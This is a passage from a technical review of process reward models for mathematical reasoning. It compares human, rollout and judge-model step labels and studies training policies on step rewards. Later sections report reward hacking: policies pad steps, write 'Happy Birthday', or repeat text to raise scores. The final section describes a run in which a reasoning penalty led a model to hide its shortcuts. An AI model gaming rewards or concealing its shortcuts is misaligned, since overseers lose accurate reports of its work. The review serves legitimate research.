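| Step labels from the large PRM | Yes | Yes |
| One verdict per solution from the large PRM | No | Yes |
| Final answer checked against the key | No | No |

Step labels gave the best results in best-of-500 selection at every dataset size. Verdicts from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than the answer key, which the team attributed to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Locating errors and denying credit to such solutions therefore each helped to choose answers. Rollout labels can help locate errors but still give those solutions credit. The experiment did not include rollout labels, so it cannot show how much of the benefit they would capture.

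Step labels helped a lot here, although PRM800K gave no advantage in the Qwen team's best-of-8 test. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's small reward models scored solutions from the same model that had written their training data, while the Qwen team used a PRM trained on GPT-4's solutions to score a different model's solutions. The Qwen team also chose from eight solutions instead of 500, which gives a good reward model less opportunity to outperform the others.

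The number of labels also matters. Uesato's team found similar final-answer accuracy with both kinds of supervision. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their own experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels outperformed outcome labels as the data grew.

### How far the label comparison can be trusted

The four PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison differed in more than the type of label. ProcessBench follows nearly the same labelling rule as PRM800K, in which a person marks the first error and stops, so a PRM trained on PRM800K is trained on nearly the same task that ProcessBench tests. A rollout-trained PRM could predict success accurately and still score low on ProcessBench.

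Other differences put the human labels at a disadvantage. PRM800K had less than a third as many examples as the larger rollout set. Its solutions came from GPT-4, while those in ProcessBench came from Qwen and Llama models. The solutions in the larger rollout set also came from Qwen models.

The comparison between judge-model and rollout labels is the cleanest because both were applied to the same solutions. The PRM trained on judge-model labels scored 46.5 on ProcessBench, 6.4 points higher than the one trained on rollout labels. However, the judge had about ten times as many parameters as the PRM, so the PRM could have learned some of the larger model's knowledge of mathematics from its labels. Much of that knowledge did not reach the PRM, since the judge itself scored 61.2 when prompted directly.

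All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the August 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues still cites the comparison as evidence that automatic step labels can be worse than labels from judge models and people.

A newer experiment partly repeats the pattern. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Qwen3-4B on human step labels or on outcomes. In best-of-N selection on solutions from six policies, with N between 8 and 128, a standard PRM trained on human labels averaged 69.1% and a value model trained on outcomes averaged 73.9%. For finding errors, they compared two versions of their own design, which can learn from either kind of label. The version trained on human labels scored 58.3 on ProcessBench, and the version trained on outcome labels scored 56.2.

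Training on outcome labels thus worked clearly better for choosing answers and nearly as well for finding errors. But the PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. The outcome-labelled data had also passed through a language-model filter meant to remove solutions whose answer did not match the quality of their reasoning, so it included some judgement of the process.

The results also depended on the type of policy. One of the six policies was a DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering. On its solutions, the PRM trained on human labels reached 46.0%, below the 51.6% from picking a solution at random, while the outcome-trained model reached 62.4%. Gan and colleagues note that annotation in PRM800K stops at the first error, so a PRM trained on it is given no examples of a model recovering from a mistake. This may explain the poor result.

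### Where the models stood in 2026

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs and prompted language models on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark of 3,595 solutions in science and logic, where human annotators had also marked the first error. The prompted models reasoned at length before giving a verdict. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Source of its step judgements | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben average F1 |
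|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Prompted judge | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted judge | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge model combined | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge model combined | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| SCAN-Pro-7B | Rollout labels with noise reduction | 64.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 | 18.7 |

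The PRM trained with SCAN's noise reduction scored eight points higher on ProcessBench than a PRM of the same size and model family trained on PRM800K. So the weakness that the Qwen team found in 2025 is specific to raw rollout labels, and developers can remove much of it without human judges. The human-labelled baseline could also change, because its data date from 2023 and nobody has collected a comparable set from current models.

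Prompted judges lead partly because they can reason through a solution before judging it, whereas these PRMs score it in a single pass. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 54.1 when it answered directly and 73.6 when it reasoned first. The small judge that Fan's team trained on outcomes alone also reasons in writing, and it scored 85.2. So whether a model reasons before judging can matter more than whether its training labels came from people or from final answers.

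Step labels may not be necessary. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without them, and it beat their prompted-judge baseline by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

ProcessBench no longer separates the best models well. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, higher than any score in the table. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models that reason at length score above 90 when they only have to detect that a solution contains an error. It attributes this to the benchmark's solutions, which came from models that don't reason at length and make more elementary mistakes. Small differences between studies mean little, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 in Zheng and colleagues' test and 52.6 in the LSR-Ben team's.

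Harder tests use solutions from stronger models. One such test, *Hard2Verify*, took over 500 hours of human annotation, and many open models for checking steps did much worse on it than larger proprietary ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) says its problems come from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many such problems ask for a proof. Developers cannot label the steps of a proof by sampling completions and comparing final answers, so PRMs trained on rollouts have to apply what they learned from other kinds of problems to proofs.

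The LSR-Ben results suggest that such transfer is difficult. Every model in the table did worse in science and logic than in mathematics, and the PRMs' scores fell the most. In flawed solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best language models. The language models were somewhat more likely to flag a correct step before the error as wrong (28.6% against 22.7%). Outside mathematics, PRMs trained on human labels scored 18.7 on average and those trained on rollout labels scored 19.8, so the choice of labels made almost no difference.

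## Training on judged steps and outcomes together

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its released PRMs on both a judge's assessment of each step and the success of the step's rollouts. These PRMs were much better at finding errors than the models the team had trained on only one kind of label. If the two kinds of label carried the same information, combining them would do little more than average out noise. Several methods now combine them, and experiments with these methods give some idea of what each kind of label adds.

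### Keeping the solutions where the labels agree

In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues locate the first error in each solution by two methods. The first uses rollouts and marks the first step from which all eight completions fail. The second uses a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which analyses the solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first mistake. A solution stays in the training data only if both methods mark the same step or neither finds an error.

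The filter kept about 40% of the team's 860,000 solutions. In the counting problem, it would drop the solution with 201 multiples of 5, because a competent judge would reject that step even though three rollouts from it succeeded. It would also drop the laborious method, where the judge would find no error but every rollout failed. In the remaining data, a good label usually means both that a step is sound and that the completer can reach the correct answer from it.

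A verdict that both methods reach can be much more reliable than a verdict from either method alone. Suppose a solution has five steps, so there are six possible verdicts (an error in one of the five steps, or no error). Each method picks the right verdict half the time and otherwise picks at random among the other five. The two then agree on 30% of solutions, and five in six of their shared verdicts are right. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. If both miss an error, the faulty step stays in the data labeled as correct.

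A PRM trained on the surviving 40% found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. The three hardly differed in best-of-8 selection. Here the rollouts helped to pick out the more useful judge labels, but they did not improve error finding over the judge's labels alone.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on three million unfiltered solutions, but after the filter halved the set, hard labels did substantially better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. Zhang and colleagues explain that soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1, which makes them harder to tell from wrong ones, and that eight completions give only a crude estimate of the success rate. The best-of-8 result casts some doubt on the idea that a PRM chooses answers well because it has learned success rates,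 since soft labels record those rates in more detail.

For the released models, the team started from about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. These scores can't be attributed entirely to filtering, because the released models also trained on more data than the models in the 860,000-solution experiment.

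The released models were also much better at finding errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Of the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the smaller model located the error in about 290 and the larger one in about 342, compared with about 174 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. The filter cannot have left many training examples of this kind, because rollouts seldom find an error when the solution reached the right answer, and the filter removes solutions on which the rollouts and the judge disagree. The models probably learned to detect mistakes from failed solutions and applied this to successful ones. Raw rollout labels would interfere with this by marking many similar mistakes as good.

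*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by filtering the policy's solutions according to how well their step scores agree with the final result.

### Modelling errors and repairs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a search could use both the correctness of a step and its chance of leading to the right answer. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train a PRM on the target

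$$V_t = r_t + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma^{\,n_m-t} z_m$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward for the step itself, and $z_m$ is 1 if rollout *m* reaches the right answer. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the second term when the rollout ends many steps later, at step $n_m$. With γ close to 1, the target is about 1 both for a sound step from which every rollout fails and for a wrong step from which every rollout succeeds, so the sum cannot distinguish them. The step reward may also come from an existing PRM, and if that PRM learned from rollouts, both terms depend on final answers.

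Gan and colleagues keep the two signals apart in a method called Reasoning State Propagation. After each step, the solution is in one of two states. In the good state, the argument contains no unresolved error, and in the bad state it does. For every step, the network estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step turns a good state bad, and a repair probability β, the chance that it turns a bad state good. The probability *g* of a good state starts at 1 and changes with each step:

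$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

The table applies this, with invented probabilities, to a solution of the counting problem that corrects itself.

| Step | Break | Repair | Good state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 333 multiples of 3" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "There are 201 multiples of 5" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "In fact 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

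The last figure is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80. The score falls at the mistake and recovers at the correction, whereas the rule Uesato and colleagues used would count every step after the mistake as wrong.

Human step labels train *g* at each step that a person marked. For solutions with only an outcome label, the loss applies to the final state alone, but that state depends on every earlier break and repair probability, so the training signal passes back through them. The signal's strength at a step depends on how much the state after that step affects the ending. After the second step, a solution in a good state has a 0.95 chance of finishing in a good state, and one in a bad state has a 0.80 chance. Because these chances are close, the right answer is weak evidence about the second step, and it lowers the model's probability that the step left an error only from 90% to 88%.

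If the third step's repair probability were 0.05 instead, the same right answer would lower the probability that the second step was wrong to 32%, because a correct second step would be the most likely explanation for that answer. An ORM trained with the outcome copied to every step would get the label "good" for the second step in either case.

The method still assumes that a right answer means a sound final state. The masks solution violates this assumption because its answer is right even though no later step repairs its nonsensical line. Training on that outcome would push the network to accept the line or to treat a later step as a repair. Gan and colleagues rely on filtered outcome data to keep such cases rare.

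The main model is Qwen3-4B trained on 20% of PRM800K, plus three outcome-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one. The table gives average accuracy for best-of-N selection and beam search, and F1 for ProcessBench.

| Training | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
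| Both, without repair | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 |
| Both, with the outcome signal blocked from earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 |

Adding human labels to outcomes barely improved the model's ability to choose answers, but the combined model beat models trained on either source alone by more than seven points at finding errors. This is good evidence that the two sources carry different information, although the combined model also saw more examples than the one trained only on human labels. Outcomes can, for example, provide evidence of recovery from errors, which PRM800K mostly lacks.

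How a model uses the labels also matters. A value model with the outcome copied to every step scored 37.6 on ProcessBench, while the two-state model scored 56.2 from outcomes alone. A standard PRM that used both kinds of label but applied the outcome only at the last step scored 61.5.

The trained network uses the links between steps less than the design suggests. For a typical step, changing the probability of a good state at the previous step by 0.10 changes the probability at the current step by only about 0.01. The outcome signal shrinks at the same rate as it passes back through the steps, so it mostly trains the last few steps directly. Even so, blocking it lowered the ProcessBench score by four points.

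The combined model still scores lower than the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench, 65.8 to 70.5 in Gan and colleagues' own test. It scores higher on MATH problems, the source of all its human labels, and lower on the other three sets. In beam search, it beats the Qwen model by an average of 5.6 points.

### A written verdict with an outcome reward

In *StepWiser*, Xiong and colleagues trained a judge that writes an analysis before each verdict, but its reward depends only on whether the verdict matches a label made from 16 rollouts per step. They prompted the judge to check whether the step contains "any explicit errors". In one published example, the judge rejects a step about a game with pebbles because the solution had required two totals to differ by at most one, which is not a requirement of the game.

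The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench when trained on labels based on the effective reward, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of label scored 39.7. With plain hard labels, the judge scored 53.8 and the classifier 38.9. Earlier rollout-trained PRMs were therefore weak at finding errors partly because of how they learned from the labels.

The written analysis helped the larger model much more. With labels based on the ratio of success rates, removing the analysis lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9, but the 1.5-billion-parameter judge's score only from 36.2 to 34.3. This suggests that the larger model already had much of the ability to recognise errors, and that the reward taught it to use that ability.

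Xiong and colleagues also argue that a judge learns more from labels for each step than from a single outcome per solution, because their StepWiser judge beat RL Tango, a 7-billion-parameter verifier rewarded only for its final verdict, by 18 points. Fan and colleagues later trained a judge with outcome rewards alone that scored far higher than either, but it started from a newer and stronger model. Their run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the model family StepWiser was built on, supports Xiong's argument better, because that model seemed to learn a shortcut for spotting failed solutions. Step labels make such a shortcut harder to use, since a general impression that a solution will fail does not show which step to reject.

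Training on rollout labels counts as process supervision under Lightman and colleagues' definition but not under the safety researchers' standard, and the same is true when the judge writes a verdict. In the masks solution, the judge would earn a reward for accepting the line that puts two days in a day and nothing for correctly objecting to it.

This training preserves careful reading only where it predicts success. A person could inspect the written analysis and overrule a verdict whose reasons were bad, but that would add a source of supervision that the training does not include.

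### Step labels without an answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, do not use the final answer. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing a reference answer, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the team randomly picked one written verification that matched the majority on every step. They used these verifications to train a PRM, built from the 14-billion-parameter model, to produce the verdicts.

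The PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. One trained on a single verification per solution scored 63.9, and one trained with a verifier that had seen the reference answer scored 66.4. According to Rahman and colleagues, the last score was lower because seeing the reference answer misleads the verifier into accepting flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejecting sound steps when it is wrong.

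That may happen, but the scores do not show that the reference answer was harmful overall. The verifier with the answer appears to have read each solution only once, so its score should be compared with 63.9, the score for one reading without the answer. The answer added 2.5 points to that score, and using 16 readings instead added 3.6. The team did not report a score for 16 readings with the answer, which would show whether the two gains add up.

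The team checked the labels by annotating 788 steps without seeing how they had been labelled. The majority verdicts matched these annotations on 89% of steps, and single verifications matched on 76%. If each verification had an independent 76% chance of being right, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from annotation mistakes, but much of it probably comes from steps that the verifier repeatedly misreads, where more votes only make the wrong label more likely. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, which they say offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

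ScalePRM shows that a PRM can surpass its judge without any information from final answers. When Rahman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the verifier, the resulting PRM scored 61.8 with one reading per step and 65.1 with 16, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself scores 52.2 as a prompted judge. The 12-point lead of the released 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM over the judge that helped to label its data therefore need not have come from the rollouts.

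### What each signal supplies

The four methods use the final answer in very different ways. They also use different base models and amounts of data, so their scores cannot be used to rank them.

| Work | Model size | What decides whether a step is correct | Role of the final answer | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | A judge model and rollouts, when they agree | Removes doubtful judge labels | 73.5 |
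| Gan and colleagues | 4 billion | People, for a fifth of PRM800K | Trains the final state of solutions that nobody marked | 65.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 7 billion | The success rate of rollouts | Determines the whole reward | 61.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 billion | The majority of 16 readings by a model | None | 67.5 |

A model that judges a step by reading it can reject a mistake that leaves the answer unchanged. It needs no answer key, so it can also judge proofs and other work without a single right answer. But a model that misjudges a step tends to misjudge it every time.

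The final answer does not depend on the judge, so it can reveal a mistake that all 16 readings miss, if the mistake changes the answer. This is the main reason to use rollouts alongside a judge instead of running more readings. It applies least to solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, where the two signals differ most. In these solutions, rollouts can lead a filter to discard a correct objection, but they cannot supply one that the judge missed.

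## What a policy learns when it is trained on step rewards

A PRM can be good at finding errors and still train a policy badly. During reinforcement learning, the policy may learn to raise its scores by reasoning better, or by writing text that scores well for some other reason. Most experiments, including those behind Math-Shepherd's PPO results and the gains from process advantage verifiers, count only correct answers, so their results don't show which happened. The 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues is an exception, because people read what the trained policies had written.

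### Trace error after reinforcement learning

The policies had 70 billion parameters and learned by expert iteration. In each round, a search procedure collects solutions that are better than the policy's usual ones, and the policy then learns to imitate them. The team ran up to five rounds.

Some policies started from a base model with five worked examples in its prompt and saw no other human reasoning. Others started from a model already fine-tuned on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The search then chose what to imitate in one of three ways:

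- Final answers: sample 96 solutions and imitate ones with the right answer.
- ORM scores: sample 96 solutions and imitate the one with the highest score.
- PRM scores: treat each step as its own episode and keep the highest-scoring of 96 candidates, until the solution states an answer or reaches 15 steps.

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. The PRM helped choose one for the PRM-trained policy, and an ORM helped choose one for each of the others. Judges then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each policy. In the table, the lower end of each range includes only solutions in which both judges found a fault, and the upper end includes those in which either did.

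| Starting point | Trained on | Trace error | Range | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM scores | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |

The top two rows are evidence that outcome labels need not lead to bad reasoning. Neither policy was trained on human step labels, and the ORM was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Yet training on the ORM's scores more than halved the trace error. The team attributes this to the ORM's tendency to favour sound steps, whereas a bare answer check accepts any solution with the correct final answer. The masks solution, with its error about two days in a day, came from the policy in the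 top row.

The ranges weaken this result considerably. If both judges must find a fault, the order reverses, with 2.1% (about four solutions) for the policy trained on final answers and 2.6% (about five) for the one trained on ORM scores. The original gap comes entirely from solutions that only one judge rejected. Some of those judges may have caught subtle errors, and others may have objected to style.

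The training signal made no measurable difference to trace error among the policies that started from human solutions. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200. This does not show that outcomes can replace human judgement, because the PRM had also learned from outcomes. The team built it by fine-tuning the ORM on the human labels. They also did not use PRM scores to train a policy that started from five examples, where there was more bad reasoning to remove.

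Using a reward model to choose among 96 solutions also hides much of what the policies themselves learned. The policy trained on human solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 12.1% under majority voting, but 3.7% when the ORM chose the solution. The team reports no majority-voting figure for the policies trained on reward-model scores.

Bad reasoning was a practical problem even for users who want only answers. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores. This cut wrong answers about fivefold for policies that had learned from human solutions, but only threefold for the five-example policy trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are sound.

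### How policies exploit step scores

Five rounds of imitation give a policy few chances to find text that the reward model scores highly but that isn't good. Current reinforcement learning updates the policy hundreds or thousands of times, which gives it many more.

The usual practice of crediting each step with its own reward and all later ones makes it easier for a policy to raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose a PRM gives every sound step 0.9. A four-step solution earns 3.6, and the same solution with six harmless restatements added earns 9.0. A reward for the final answer alone cannot grow with the number of steps.

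Summing can also reward the opening of a failed solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a nine-step example from one of its training runs. The first three steps plan the work and score well, but several later steps are wrong. With summed rewards, the opening step gets a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step gets −1.07. The update makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and a policy trained this way ends up planning without solving the problem.

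Their PRM had learned from PRM800K, so human judgement of the steps did not prevent this. They documented other exploits of the same PRM:

- One policy put its entire solution into a single very long step. The training compared step rewards with the average per step in other solutions, which penalised solutions with more steps.
- Another stopped doing mathematics and wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows it.

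Another run, which combined the PRM with an answer check, failed because of repetition. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the check, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from repetitive solutions, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. Neither the answer check nor the PRM detected the repetition, and the PRM's training data contained no such text.

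PRMs with other kinds of labels can be exploited too. Setlur's team found that a policy rewarded with rollout values learned to begin every solution by rephrasing the problem. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the product of its step scores from the Qwen team's released PRM, whose labels required rollouts and a judge model to agree. The policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 10.0%, against 24.8% for a policy trained on outcomes. Since the step scores were multiplied, summation cannot be the only cause of such failures.

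The policy had learned to write in a particular style. In one published example, it works through a geometry problem in long, neatly numbered steps and gets the wrong answer. On a set of hard problems, the PRM used in training gave its solutions an average score of 0.51, while the Math-Shepherd PRM gave them 0.03. For a policy trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Each policy answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the first policy's higher score from the training PRM did not reflect better mathematics. A policy with 7 billion parameters was damaged much less, losing about one point on the six benchmarks.

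### Crediting the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, in a method they call PURE. Write $r_i$ for the PRM's reward for step *i* of an *n*-step solution, and *w* for the step with the lowest reward. The credit for step *t* is then

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\qquad G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \leq w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

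Padding no longer helps, because another good step cannot raise the minimum. The version used in practice softens the minimum by giving most of the weight to the lowest rewards. In the nine-step example, every step becomes less likely, and the first wrong step has the largest negative credit (−0.32, compared with −0.14 for the opening step).

With summed rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the policy scored lower than before training. With the minimum step reward, training stayed stable for over 200 updates. But every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually degenerated. One did so at update 270 through the "Happy Birthday" exploit, with the process reward rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Using the minimum may even encourage this exploit, since each additional step is another chance of a low score.

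Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Outcomes only | PRM only | PRM, with outcomes for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

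The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many updates as training on outcomes to reach the same accuracy. These are real gains from human step labels, but each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the table does not show any later collapse. Also, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the combined method's lead over outcome training comes from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the combined method averages 46.0 and outcome training 45.3. The combined method's leads on the other two models do not depend on AMC23.

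These experiments show that a human-labelled PRM can help a policy reach right answers, but they did not measure trace error, so they don't show whether the policy also reasoned better.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

The best-known verdict against PRMs comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained a widely copied reasoning model. For mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

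The team had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the reward model then needs retraining.

Rollout labels avoid the first two difficulties, because they need neither meaningful steps nor a judgement of whether each step is correct. They do nothing to prevent reward hacking, but an ORM would not either. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for its reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. This objection applies to learned rewards under heavy optimisation, so it is little help in deciding whether to supervise steps or answers.

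*DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for doubt that bears more directly on rollout labels. As solutions get longer, the model reflects and revises more, so later text may contradict what came before. This makes the final reward harder to predict from a partial solution. The paper makes this point about the value model that PPO trains alongside the policy, but a PRM trained on rollouts has to make the same prediction.

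### Step scores when outcomes give no signal

Training on checked outcomes has since become the default for mathematics and code. In their August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues call it a strong foundation for learning from experience, but warn that feedback is easier to exploit the less it depends on independent evidence.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has also become common. It samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If every solution fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. When a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight solutions in a group of eight fail 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that every solution sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model failed on 41.7% of problems from MATH and 79.2% of those from a harder collection. One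 pass of training reduced these figures only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

VeriGate, which they published in May 2026, uses step scores only for these groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds on outcomes alone. If every answer is wrong, the PRM scores the steps, and each step *j* of solution *i* gets the credit

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)} \qquad\qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

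where $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar{c}$ and σ(*c*) are the mean and standard deviation of *c* over the group. A failed solution can thus still teach the policy something if some of its steps were better than others.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, for every group | 10.0% |
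| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting when the scores applied mattered more than how they were combined. Even the product of step scores, which had failed badly without the restriction, worked with it.

VeriGate still sums later rewards, the practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for exploitation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the credits stay the same if the policy shifts or stretches every *c* for a problem equally. But the proof does not cover padding, because padding adds most to the early steps of the longest solutions.

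The gains are modest. The small policy improved by 3.0 points, and the 7-billion-parameter policy improved by 1.6, from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gain on each benchmark. For the larger policy, solving one more of the 30 problems in the AIME competition counts as a 50% improvement on that benchmark. Another variant of GRPO, which uses no step scores, brought the small policy to 26.6%.

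In September 2026, Gan and colleagues used the same rule, giving each step its own score without adding the scores of later steps. They compared several reward models with one policy.

| Source of step scores when all answers are wrong | Average on six benchmarks | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 59.0 | 67.4 |
| Value model trained on outcomes | 62.9 | 69.2 |
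| Qwen team's PRM | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| Gan and colleagues' model, trained on both | 65.4 | 70.7 |

The policy scored 59.2 before training, so using the human-labelled PRM erased the entire gain that training on outcomes alone would have produced. As in the paper's other tests, that PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. The best result leads only because of its AIME score. Groups in which every answer is wrong should be most common on hard problems, so a gain on AIME is plausible, but the benchmark is small.

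This use of step scores does not solve the trace-error problem, whatever its effect on accuracy. In a mixed group, the answer check alone determines the reward, so a solution like the one about the masks earns full credit. Agrawal and colleagues report better reasoning, but their evidence is a higher score from a second PRM, not a reader's assessment.

### The cost of judging the reasoning directly

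The obvious remedy, rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, can make a model less open about the shortcuts it takes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

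According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If that measure tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It was a small run, though, and not part of any production model.

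Human-judged step rewards also depend on what the policy writes, which is what caused the trouble. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written steps need not match the reasoning inside the network. A policy penalised for the nonsensical line about the masks could learn to understand days, or it could learn to leave the line out and write only "6 × 2 = 12". Trace error would fall either way, because judges can mark only the steps they are shown.

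The analogy is limited because Google's run did not test labels that reward correct mathematical steps. Its penalty targeted signs of cheating, and the model could presumably still earn its reward by cheating without writing it down. A judge of mathematical steps rewards correct work, and in most mathematics, writing a correct derivation is a good way to reach the answer. Lightman's judges also accepted only steps whose calculations a reader could easily verify, so a policy could not earn their approval by skipping the hard part.

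Rollout labels put less of this pressure on the text, because a candid admission or a tidy explanation affects the label only if it changes the completer's chance of success. Training on these labels therefore gives a policy less incentive to hide shortcuts, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts that work.
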